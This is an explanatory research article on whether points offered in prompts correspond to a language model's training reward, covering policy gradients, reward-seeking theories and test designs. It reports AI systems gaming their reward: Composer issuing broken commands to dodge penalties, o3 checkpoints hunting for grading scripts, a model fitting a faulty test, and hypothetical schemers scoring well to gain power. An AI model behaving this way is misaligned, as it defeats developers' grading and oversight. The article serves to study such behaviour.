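# Whether points offered in a prompt correspond to the reward a language model was trained on

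## What is the reward in training, and does a model in use receive it?

Reinforcement learning is the stage of a language model's training in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Engineers call the score the reward. Researchers have also offered models rewards in the everyday sense of something one receives and may want, by writing offers of points, grades, credit or money into the prompt. Some then treat the model's choices as evidence about how it relates to the scoring that shaped it, which is valid only if the two kinds of reward are linked. The strongest evidence on whether they are dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from copies that OpenAI saved while training a single model.

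In the simplest version of such a probe, a user gives a model a coding task and adds that it will receive 10 points if it gives up now and none if it finishes. If the model gives up, nobody records the points and the model's weights don't change. Giving up therefore doesn't necessarily show that training left the model with a desire for reward strong enough to outweigh the task. The user may also have implied that quitting is fine. Published probes also offer rewards that the model never receives. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) offered models a choice of two tasks and, in one condition, promised 1,000 dollars for completing a particular one. The experimenters stopped the model once it had named its choice and its reason, before it could do any of the work.

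### How a reward changes a model

A language model takes in text and uses billions of stored numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It writes an answer by drawing one piece at a time according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers, and reinforcement learning depends on that variety.

In each round of training, the training program gives the model a prompt, and the model writes an answer. A grader outside the model turns the answer into a number. The grader may be a suite of software tests, a person, another language model, or a reward model, which is a separate network that predicts how people would rate an answer. The training program then changes the model's weights slightly, so that a well-graded answer becomes more likely and a badly graded one less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed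 with sycophancy* (2025) describes this loop for ChatGPT and lists some of the things the number depends on, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The company has to decide how much each of these counts.

The simplest form of the update, the basic policy gradient, fits on one line:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \, R(x,y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

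Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, and $\theta$ is all the model's weights. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with those weights gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reward $R(x,y)$ is a single number from the grader, and the learning rate $\alpha$ scales the size of each step. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the gradient. For each weight, it measures how fast the logarithm of the answer's probability would rise if that weight went up a little. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient makes the answer more likely. The size of the reward affects how far they move, and its sign determines whether they move in that direction or the opposite one.

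For example, a toy model might have only two possible answers to one prompt, A and B, and only two weights, $a$ and $b$. The probability of A is $e^a/(e^a+e^b)$. Both weights start at 0, so each answer has probability 0.50. The model samples A, and the grader returns a reward of 1. The gradient is $1 - 0.50 = 0.50$ for $a$ and $-0.50$ for $b$. With a learning rate of 1, $a$ becomes 0.50 and $b$ becomes −0.50, and the probability of A rises to $e^{0.5}/(e^{0.5}+e^{-0.5})$, about 0.73. A reward of 0 would have left it at 0.50, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 0.27.

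If the model had drawn B, and the grader had returned 1 for that as well, B's probability would have risen to 0.73 instead. Raw reward favours whichever answer the model happened to try. Working algorithms therefore replace it with a measure of how good an answer is relative to the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) calls this measure an advantage. If the average answer earns 0.5, a reward of 1 counts only as 0.5, and A's probability rises to 0.62 rather than 0.73. If every answer earns 10, the advantage is zero and the weights don't change. So even in training, the effect of "10 points" depends on what the other answers would have earned.

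### What an offer of 10 points changes

In the formula, the reward multiplies a change to $\theta$. An offer typed into a prompt becomes part of $x$ and leaves $\theta$ unchanged, but it can still change the model's behaviour a lot because the probabilities also depend on $x$. Suppose the line about 10 points raises the chance of giving up from 0.50 to 0.73, the same size of shift as in the toy update. The two effects would look the same within that conversation. But if the line is deleted, the chance returns to 0.50, whereas a model whose weights have changed keeps the new tendency in every later conversation until someone trains it again. Points, grades or credit that exist only as text in the prompt are in-context points, as opposed to the training reward.

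Points offered in a prompt can strongly affect a model's behavior even when no reward follows. *Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming* reports an experiment with Qwen-3-Coder-30B, an openly available coding model. The prompt asked the model to install a type checker in a small software package, commit the result, and fix any errors the checker found, of which there were 258. One version of the prompt closed with a paragraph announcing all-or-nothing grading, and another closed with a paragraph announcing credit in proportion to the errors fixed. The model began a genuine repair in 1 of 100 runs with all-or-nothing grading, 41 with proportional credit, and 2 with no grading paragraph. The paper states, "No reward is actually delivered."

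These results don't establish that the model was pursuing a higher score, because the proportional paragraph also indicated that a partial repair was worth having, and a model could act on that without pursuing credit. The rate of commits that dodged the errors was 12 in 100 under both gradings. The model mentioned grading in only 7 of the proportional runs, and the test covered one model, working without written reasoning, on one task. Still, the jump from 1 to 41 shows that text about credit can substantially change what a model does without changing its weights.

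Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as marking a difficult test so that the test program skips it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use that example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* to distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, which they define as representing the grader and conditioning behaviour on beliefs about what it rewards. A model can skip tests out of a narrow learned habit, without representing a grader, while a reward-seeker can behave impeccably if it believes that good behaviour scores well. So cheating on tests does not by itself show that a model seeks reward. Accepting 10 points to quit is not reward hacking either, because the model did what the prompt offered the points for.

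### What a model can see of its reward

The grader's number normally never appears in the text that the model reads. *Models Don't Get Reward* compares reinforcement learning to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding from those that do, rather than giving a dog a biscuit for sitting. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, though none has ever had a biscuit. The comparison is loose, because a breeder waits for useful variations to appear, while training calculates which way to move every weight. But it gets the timing right, because the model has finished writing by the time the grader returns its number, which affects the next version of the model. Researchers disagree about whether repeated updates can nonetheless produce a model that wants reward.

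In some settings, the model can read information about its score. A coding model often runs tests as it works and reads the results, so if the grader uses the same tests, the model has in effect seen most of its grade in advance. In a task with several turns, the model can read a complaint about its first attempt before making its second. Some designs also use the model's own writing to calculate its reward, as in the self-grading set-ups that Africa and Ting (2025) studied in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*

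However, a number labelled "reward" may not be the reward used in training. In one environment from *Why do models task game?*, DeepSeek v4 Pro has to write a function that recognises prime numbers and then run a submission script. One of the six tests wrongly treats 7 as not prime. The model can open the script and see that it calculates a field labelled "reward" and saves it to a file. An honest solution earns 5/6 in one variant and 0 in the other, where every test must pass. DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote code to fit the faulty test more often when an honest solution earned 0. But this was an experiment on a finished model, and the "reward" was saved to a file on the test machine and not used to update the model's weights. From inside the task, a model would find it hard to distinguish such a file from one that a real training run would use. A model that has met similar scripts in training may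 respond to both in the same way, so an observer can't tell from its response whether it took the script to be part of training.

### Do models in use receive any reward?

A model in use usually receives no reward, because its weights stay fixed after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in early 2026 that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job does not affect the weights at all. Memory features do not change this. A chatbot that recalls a user's name from an earlier session is reading stored notes, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* distinguishes this kind of remembering from learning. If a chatbot noted down its 10 points, it would only have more text to read. A monitor may also score or block a deployed model's outputs, but those scores do not change the weights unless someone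 trains on them.

Companies do, however, train models on user feedback. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it teaches its models partly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it added that the update had introduced an extra reward signal based on those ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. When a user's rating is used in this way, it contributes to the reward for training a later model, and the version that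 wrote the answer receives nothing.

On the Sunday night OpenAI edited the system prompt, the text that the model reads before a conversation, which softened the behaviour without changing the weights. On the Monday it began restoring the model's earlier weights, which took about a day.

Cursor, the maker of a code editor, has used a much shorter training loop for its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company turns programmers' reactions into reward. In its simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of acceptance, showing it earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$ on average, so training pushes the model to show suggestions only when acceptance is at least 25% likely. Each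 step took one and a half to two hours, including sending the new version to users and collecting the data. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. Programmers supplied the reward by accepting or ignoring suggestions, and neither they nor the model had to read a number. According to the post, most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid raters and released a new model every few months.

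By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company converts users' responses into reward signals, adjusts the weights, checks the result against its own tests and can release a new version as often as every five hours. So for some products a model in use does receive reward, at least if "the model" means the product rather than one fixed set of weights.

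Composer also hacked its reward. Cursor at first threw out any example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, and Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues write as if the model had worked out the trick, and perhaps it had, but the update rule alone can produce the same habit. In the two-answer model, suppose A is an honest attempt at a task that is too hard and B is a broken command. A fails and is scored −1, so its probability drops from 0.50 to 0.27. B is not scored, because Cursor discards it, but its probability rises to 0.73 because the two must add up to 1. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures. It later had to adjust the reward again, when Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, having learned that it would not be penalized for code it did not write.

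None of this turns an offer in a prompt into reward. Cursor's systems score what users do with the model's work. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that comes closer, because it trains an agent on whatever follows each of its actions, including the user's next message. In that system, a user who typed "well done, 10 points" after the agent gave up might push its weights towards giving up. The effect would come from how the system scored the praise, and it would be much the same without the points.

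## What would a reward-seeking model do with points that are not its reward?

Points in a prompt could tempt a model by resembling its training reward only if training had made it want reward. In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that training mostly would not do this. A training update strengthens whatever computation led to a high-scoring answer, and that computation need not have involved thinking about scores.

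Turner's example is an agent whose trainer presses a button each time the agent puts rubbish in a bin. While the agent works, it is processing rubbish, bins and the route between them, so the button presses strengthen habits of noticing and carrying rubbish. If the agent later works out that the button causes the updates and that it could press the button itself, nothing in its history inclines it to do so. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would strengthen the habit of pressing it, and an agent that spent its time doing that would stop clearing up rubbish.

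Turner argued that training can keep whatever earns high reward without producing agents that want high reward, just as evolution favoured genes that spread, yet people do not live mainly to spread their genes. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always comes with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training favours heading for red things as strongly as wanting reward. Turner did expect trained agents to care about reward a little, alongside stronger concerns, and limited the argument to methods like the basic policy gradient.

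In 2025 Turner withdrew one supporting argument. It said that thoughts about reward would need to appear early in training to become central, when an agent would not yet know what reward was. Language models do know, because before they receive any reward they are pretrained on enormous amounts of text, some of it about graders and reward hacking. If a model then happens to reason that the grader probably checks only the final number, and scores well, the update can strengthen that way of reasoning. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward and may act it out.

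Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce such a model spontaneously. He doesn't count reward hacking as a counterexample, since a model can hard-code the answers to a test without caring about the reward. A model's written reasoning may not settle the matter either, because Turner lists four readings of a line such as "To get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating texts in which AIs reason about reward, seeking reward as a means to something else, or seeking reward for its own sake. The 2022 argument was only about the last of these.

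Turner set out what would prove the forecast wrong. A credible published result would have to show a system trained with reinforcement learning, given a clear choice between a higher reward signal and completing the task, choosing the signal more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. The preference would have to come from standard training, not from an instruction to maximise reward or practice on examples of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. An offer of 10 points in a chat couldn't meet these conditions, even if a model gave up its task for them every time, because accepting the points neither raises a reward signal nor interferes with one.

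### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Other researchers start from the same update rule but expect more reward-seeking. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris treat a model as a collection of motives that gain or lose influence according to the behaviour they cause. Suppose a coding model earns reward for each test it passes, and one of the tests is wrong. A model motivated to score highly would pass the faulty test while one motivated to write correct code would fail it, so the update strengthens the motive to score highly. Better tests would reduce this advantage, but in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that developers can't reward a model for not trying to get a high reward.

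Motives other than wanting reward could also lead a model to earn the maximum reward. Mallen and Shlegeris describe schemers, which want something beyond training, such as long-term power, and score well so that they survive to pursue it. A model could also have a patchwork of narrow motives, one for each kind of task, that together produce the same answers. A patchwork has no ready response when training adds a new kind of task, whereas a reward-seeker can still work out what the new grader is likely to reward. But if developers use only a handful of graders, one habit per grader may be enough. Training also doesn't push behaviour all the way to the maximum. Many models probably finish training without using hacks that would have raised their reward, because they never happened to try them.

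Meinke's *Physics of RL* (2026) turns the point about new tasks into a toy mathematical model. Each answer comes either with reasoning about the grader or without it. Let $p$ be the share of answers with such reasoning, $s_R$ their average reward, and $s_L$ the average reward of the rest. The core of the model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(s_R - s_L)$$

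If the two averages stayed fixed, the log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, would rise at a rate equal to the gap between the averages. With a gap of 0.2, grader reasoning that starts in 1% of answers would reach 50% after about 23 units of training time. If it started in 0.01% of answers, it would take about 46 units.

The averages change because the model gets better with practice, and at first nearly all the practice goes to answers without grader reasoning. The average for those answers may catch up before the 23 units have passed, and then $p$ stops rising. More varied training can favor grader reasoning instead, because skill at guessing what graders want may help in many environments, while a trick for one environment may help only there. In Meinke's simulations, even a very rare habit of grader reasoning came to dominate if training covered enough different environments.

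Meinke had to assume that reasoning about the grader earns more reward on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skill, and proposed experiments on small models to test both assumptions. One reader of the post objected that Meinke's model includes no penalty for learning a skill. The reader also noted that arithmetic transfers well between environments and has nothing to do with reward, so the ability to generalise can't be what defines reward-seeking.

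A model's first thoughts about the grader may come from something like demand characteristics, the psychological term for cues that let volunteers guess an experiment's purpose and adjust their behaviour to suit. A language model has read about reward models and safety tests, so it may guess what an exercise is checking even if it has no goal of its own. If the guess improves the answer, training strengthens the guessing. This explanation implies that the guessing should fade when nothing in the prompt suggests a test, whereas a model with a goal of its own should keep pursuing it. The explanation fits less well when a model looks for the grading script, as one of the o3 checkpoints did, because a model pursuing a score would do that too.

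Training might also leave little more than habits. The post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* (2026) distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Its author could easily get Anthropic's Opus model to acknowledge that users disliked it making work look more successful than it was, but could hardly ever get it to stop. A model trying to please the user, or even a careless judge, should have adapted. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research objected in the comments that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, citing the experiments on o3 checkpoints. The author accepted that evidence but maintained that the problems people see in everyday use look more like reflexes.

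### What a reward-seeker might be seeking

If training produces a model that pursues reward, how it would treat an offer of points depends on what exactly it pursues. Alex Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research) uses its title term for models that pursue their own selection by training, or something that closely leads to it. One kind wants reward on the current episode, meaning the stretch of actions that share a reward. Another wants the best return on each action, meaning the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less. These two behave alike when the only reward comes at the end, as is common for language models. An influence-seeker wants developers to keep and deploy it, and will give up reward for that.

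Mallen would separate influence-seekers from seekers of episode reward with what researchers call an honest test. Developers truthfully give the model control of its own weights and training in a sealed environment, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about current reward should do so, even though the developers will then probably train the tendency away, whereas an influence-seeker should decline. It is hard to get the model to believe the offer, and training against models that accept may only teach them to distrust the next one. Still, accepting the offer can bring actual reward, unlike accepting 10 points in a chat.

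A model can also pursue something that merely accompanied its reward in training. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a model that wants to raise the reward figure in its developers' log files. If it can do so only by passing tests, its actual reward rises too, and training strengthens the motive. If it edits the file directly, its actual reward is unchanged, and training doesn't strengthen the motive. In training where nobody can edit the file, wanting the logged figure and wanting the reward itself produce the same behaviour. By the same reasoning, a model could come to want anything that looks like a score, as long as the scores it saw in training usually rose and fell with its reward. OpenAI has published reasoning in which an o3 checkpoint talks of maximising "final reward" and then of caring only about the grade for the conversation, which suggests that it didn't strictly distinguish the two.

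A model's reason for wanting reward matters too. Researchers call reward-seeking terminal if the model wants reward for its own sake and instrumental if reward is a means to another end. In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reserved the word "schemer" for models that seek reward as part of a plan to gain power after the episode ends. His gut estimate was a roughly 25% chance that training a somewhat better-than-human model on long real-world tasks would produce one. One reason he gave for thinking schemers less likely was that they have to spend effort reasoning about their long-term plans, which training does not reward.

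Terminal and instrumental reward-seekers are hard to tell apart. In *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026), Schoen quotes the researcher Vivek Hebbar's point that schemers think about reward just as often as terminal seekers do. Højmark and colleagues use a definition of reward-seeking that covers both. Apollo Research suggests separating them by changing what a model believes about the grader's power. Both kinds should care what the grader likes, but an instrumental seeker should also care whether displeasing the grader would get in the way of its long-term goals.

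Some readers of the o3 checkpoint's reasoning concluded that it simply wanted reward on the episode. Schoen thinks nobody can currently tell whether that is true. In some tests, the checkpoint followed a visible hint about grading instead of the user's instruction. A commenter thought that only a model close to an episode-reward seeker would do something so easy to catch, because a schemer would avoid exposing itself. Schoen replied that this checkpoint had been through no safety training, so it had little reason to think that looking misaligned would hurt it. It also often reasoned that nobody would check, or that the testers intended the shortcut.

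### Ten points for giving up

In the earlier example, a user sets a coding task and offers 10 points for giving up now and none for finishing. A model that pursues its real training reward, and knows that the conversation isn't part of training, expects no reward either way, so its choice depends on its other motives. Redwood Research finds it ambiguous what such a model would do when it believes the current episode has no reward. Redwood expects developers to take steps to make reward-seekers behave reasonably in deployment, which may include training them during deployment.

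Now suppose the model thinks there is a 2% chance that the conversation is part of training. Scale the real reward from 0 to 1. If this is training, the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a grader that checks the code as usual, so that finishing earns 0.8 on average and giving up earns 0. It gives 0.1 to a grader that honours the offer, so that giving up earns 1 and finishing earns 0. The expected rewards are:

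$$\text{finish: } 0.02 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.0144 \qquad \text{give up: } 0.02 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.002$$

So the model turns the points down because it wants reward. The 2% doesn't affect the choice, because the possibility that this isn't training adds zero to both figures. At 50% they would be 0.36 and 0.05, which have the same ratio. The choice depends on how likely the model thinks it is that the offer describes its real grader. With these numbers, it would start giving up once that probability passed 4/9, or about 44%.

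The chance of being in training does matter if the model has another motive. For example, it might slightly like stopping when a user suggests it, and value that at 0.01 whether or not it is in training. At a 2% chance of training, finishing the task is worth 0.0144 and stopping 0.012, so the model finishes. At 1%, finishing is worth 0.0072 and stopping 0.011, so it stops. Redwood Research uses the term "non-conditioning" for a model that weighs its motives by the chance that it is in training. A conditioning model acts as if it were in training however strong the evidence against it, so it would compare 0.72 with 0.11 and finish the task. Training gives conditioning some advantage, though perhaps a small one, because a model that slacks off whenever it wrongly thinks training is over loses reward.

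The table applies the same reasoning to the other kinds of model.

| Kind of model | What it should do with the offer | What could change its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues its real reward and knows it is not in training | Reward gives it no preference, so other motives decide | Learning that developers will train on the conversation |
| Pursues its real reward and is unsure whether it is in training | Finishes if it expects the grader to check the work, gives up if it expects the grader to honour the offer | New evidence about the real grader |
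| Pursues anything resembling a score | Takes the points | A larger score for finishing |
| Has learned habits | Does what earned reward on similar-looking prompts, which will often mean working on the task | Wording or layout closer to other training tasks; the number of points may matter little |
| Follows instructions | Gives up if it reads the offer as the user's wish, finishes if it reads the task as the real request | A plain statement of what the user wants |
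| Seeks influence | Does whatever seems likeliest to keep it in use, which may mean refusing a bribe to abandon work | Beliefs about who will see the conversation and what they will think |
| Guesses what a test is checking | Takes or refuses the points, depending on what it thinks the tester is looking for | Removing the signs of a test |

Only the model that pursues anything resembling a score would take the points by default. Several others might also take them, including one that follows instructions and has no interest in scores. The model that wants its real reward and thinks a grader may be checking the code is among the most likely to refuse them.

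An example with invented numbers shows how far this can mislead an observer. Suppose that before the test an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model pursues anything resembling a score, a 5% chance that it pursues its real reward, and a 90% chance that it simply follows instructions. Suppose also that these three kinds of model would accept the offer 95%, 15% and 70% of the time, respectively. If the model takes the points, the chance that it is a reward-seeker of either kind falls from 10% to about 8%. If it refuses, the chance rises to about 14%. The results depend on the numbers chosen, but taking the points is evidence against reward-seeking whenever instruction-followers accept such offers more often than reward-seekers do on average.

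## What link would make choices about points informative?

Points in a prompt might be linked to the training reward in four ways. The reward may be designed to depend on the written score, so that changing the score changes the reward. Scores may have appeared alongside reward during training, so that the model learned to associate them. The model may believe that the points are its reward, or a sign of it. Or the same features inside the network may respond to both. Each of these can hold without the others, and a choice about points would be evidence of something different in each case.

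### Scores that feed into the reward

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built a link by construction into the training of a model that writes mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the model writes a proof, analyses it for mistakes, and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A second model, the verifier, then scores both the proof and the analysis. If the answer follows the required format, the reward is

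$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score that the model gave its own proof, and $m$ is the verifier's score for the analysis. Suppose the proof has minor gaps, so $s$ is 0.5, and the analysis earns full marks. The model earns 0.62 if it scores its proof 0.5, and 0.50 if it scores it 1. If the proof is worthless, admitting this earns 0.24 and claiming a perfect score earns nothing. So the number that the model writes does affect its reward, but a higher number often lowers it. A model that gave itself a 1 every time would like high scores, or be a poor judge of proofs, but it would not be maximising its reward.

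Anyone with access to the training code can check for this kind of link by changing only the written score and seeing whether the reward changes. If it doesn't, the training code doesn't link the two. An offer of 10 points in an ordinary chat would normally fail this check.

Even when the link is real, the model may not learn to use it. Some researchers have tried to train models to answer only when they are confident enough. They write a confidence target $p$ into each prompt and use the same $p$ to set the reward. A correct answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-p/(1-p)$, so a mistake loses 1 point when the target is 0.5 and 9 points when it is 0.9. To maximise its reward, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above $p$. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reproduced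 an earlier attempt and found that the trained model declined about equally often whatever the target was.

He and colleagues traced most of the problem to the training algorithm. For each question, it samples a group of answers and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, as usual, but then it divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right. With a target of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the update uses 1 and −1. With a target of 0.9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the update again uses 1 and −1. The weights change in the same way even though the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times as large.

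He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets to keep training stable. A small open model trained this way declined about 19% of questions with a target of 0.1 and about 49% with a target of 0.9. Restoring the division nearly eliminated the difference between targets.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained one model on maths problems with a penalty for wrong answers that varied from prompt to prompt, and they stated the true penalty each time. The model answered "I don't know" more often when the penalty was higher, but the rate varied by only 8 percentage points. Among separate models, each trained with a single fixed penalty, it varied by 34 percentage points. So a model can respond weakly to a stated score even when that score sets its reward, and a weak response to points in a later test is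 not good evidence that the model is indifferent to reward.

### Scores the model saw during training

A model could learn to associate points with reward if scoring rules or test results regularly appeared in its training tasks. DeepSeek's proof model is a published example. Its prompts contain the same 0, 0.5 and 1 rubric that the verifier applies, and Shao and colleagues describe the aim as making the model "explicitly aware of its reward function". *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which covers the Nemotron models, includes a prompt with the same three-level scale, but that prompt is for generating candidate proofs, so it doesn't by itself show that the scale set a reward.

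For most commercial models the evidence is indirect. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that early and late checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies saved at different points in training) searched for the grading script or opened it in up to a third of runs. The late checkpoint's reasoning also mentions scoring scripts from earlier tasks. One would expect this if the model had access to such files during training. But it could also have learned from pretraining text that coding exercises come with test scripts, and its memory of earlier tasks could be made up.

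If association is the only link, a choice about points shows that a habit from training extends to similar prompts, not that the model wants reward. A model trained to write proofs might work more carefully when it sees the three-level scale only because careful proofs earned reward after similar prompts in training.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, showing one copy the true scoring rules in its prompts and the other randomly shuffled rules that are unrelated to its reward. If only the first copy then responded to new scoring rules, the response would have come from the association between stated rules and reward. If both responded equally, it would have come from something else, such as an ordinary understanding of what points mean.

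Researchers can also vary the number of points and leave the wording alone. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) did this with 12 checkpoints from four families of small open models. In the prompt, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention some value $t$, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above $t$. With $t$ at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only their answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. The 91% figure alone therefore doesn't show that the models responded to the scoring rule.

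Moon then removed the need for the models to judge their own knowledge by giving them a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the value of abstaining in the prompt. The models only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037.

A model that ignores points is also hard to interpret. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and none for declining. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that answers every question and is right 90% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, so it would do better to decline them all.

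Mohamadi and colleagues blame training that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing is never penalised. This is an inference, because the developers haven't published their reward functions. If it is right, the models did what would have earned reward in training, and a reward-seeker that recognised the stated penalty as fictional would have done the same.

### Believing that the points count

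If a model believes that the points are its reward, or a sign of it, its choice shows how it acts when it thinks reward is at stake, even if no reward follows. This is usually what the experimenter wants to know. To test whether the model has this belief, the experimenter has to change the belief while keeping the rest of the offer the same.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models rewarded for misbehaving during training, includes prompts that could be used this way. In the basic version, a user called John claims to be a grader on the model's training run who gives low scores to hedging and partial answers. One variant changes the name to Maria, and another makes the same claim in different words. A third adds that John is off duty and that the conversation isn't being scored. A model that gives in to John but not to Maria has probably learned to react to a particular phrase.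 If it gives in to both, but refuses John when he is off duty, it seems to be responding to the prospect of a score. If it gives in to all of them, the score may not be affecting its behavior.

The off-duty variant isn't a perfect control, because John may also seem to have less authority when off duty, and a deferential model might refuse him for that reason. The model also has to believe what he says. Højmark and colleagues left the grader's preferences out of the prompt in their main experiments, because a model might not believe the prompt, or might recognise a test and do what it thought the evaluator wanted. Offers of points have the same problem, so if an offer has no effect, either the model doesn't care about reward or it didn't believe the offer.

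A model that does believe the offer may still act on it because it cares about something other than the points. For example, if it is told that the grader favours a certain style of code, it may infer that users like that style too and adopt it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem, which they call belief transfer, in their early experiments. To rule it out, a test has to make what the grader rewards conflict with what the user or developer wants.

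If a model accepted that nobody was scoring the conversation and still made the same choices about points, that would be evidence against a belief link. Its written reasoning may help show what it accepts, but a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

### Shared internal features

A model's reaction to points could also involve the same internal processing as its reaction to reward, whether or not its output would describe the points as reward. As a network processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept from a pattern in these numbers. They can also steer the model, which means strengthening or weakening the pattern while the model runs, and see whether its behaviour changes.

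Anthropic has found patterns of this kind for graders, according to Højmark and colleagues' summary of its published system cards. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Claude Fable 5's internal representations differ between environments that are easy to hack and those that are hard to hack. This difference grew during training, as did reasoning about graders that the model did not write down. Steering against the grader pattern changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

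The steering result matters most, because a probe can detect a concept that plays no part in the model's decisions. But these findings are about training episodes, and they don't show whether an offer of 10 points in a chat activates the same pattern. To test this, researchers could find the grader pattern in training episodes, check whether it appears when a user offers points, and then suppress it. If the model stopped taking the points but still accepted other kinds of offers, that would be good evidence of a shared representation, and researchers could then learn something from the choice about the mechanisms that training had shaped.

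The link would fail if points activated a pattern separate from the grader pattern, or if suppressing the grader pattern did not change the choice. A pattern that responded just as strongly to football results would also be a poor candidate, because it would probably represent scores in general.

Any of the links might hold for coding tasks and fail in chat. A coding model may have seen thousands of test results in training that closely tracked its reward, and no conversations where a user offered it points. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. They suggest that a model trained on people's ratings of its conversations may be most aware of what earns reward in chat, while one trained on software tests may be most aware of it when coding. So a model that ignores points in a chat could still respond strongly to a line reading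 "5 of 6 tests passed".

### How far one choice can shift the odds

Even if a link makes reward-seekers more likely than other models to take the points, one choice may be only weak evidence that a model is a reward-seeker. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 20% of models like the one being tested are reward-seekers and the other 80% simply follow instructions. If 90% of reward-seekers and 70% of instruction-followers take the points, then out of 1,000 models, 180 reward-seekers and 560 instruction-followers take them. A model that takes the points therefore has a 180 in 740 chance of being a reward-seeker, or about 24%, only slightly above the original 20%.

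Now suppose that the points oppose the user's request. The user wants the task finished, and text elsewhere in the prompt promises points for stopping. If 60% of reward-seekers and 5% of instruction-followers take the points, that makes 120 reward-seekers and 40 instruction-followers, so the chance rises to 75%. This test catches fewer reward-seekers, but taking the points is much stronger evidence. Both results follow from Bayes' rule:

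$$\frac{P(\text{seeker} \mid \text{takes})}{P(\text{follower} \mid \text{takes})} = \frac{P(\text{seeker})}{P(\text{follower})} \times \frac{P(\text{takes} \mid \text{seeker})}{P(\text{takes} \mid \text{follower})}$$

The last fraction is about 1.3 in the first test and 12 in the second.

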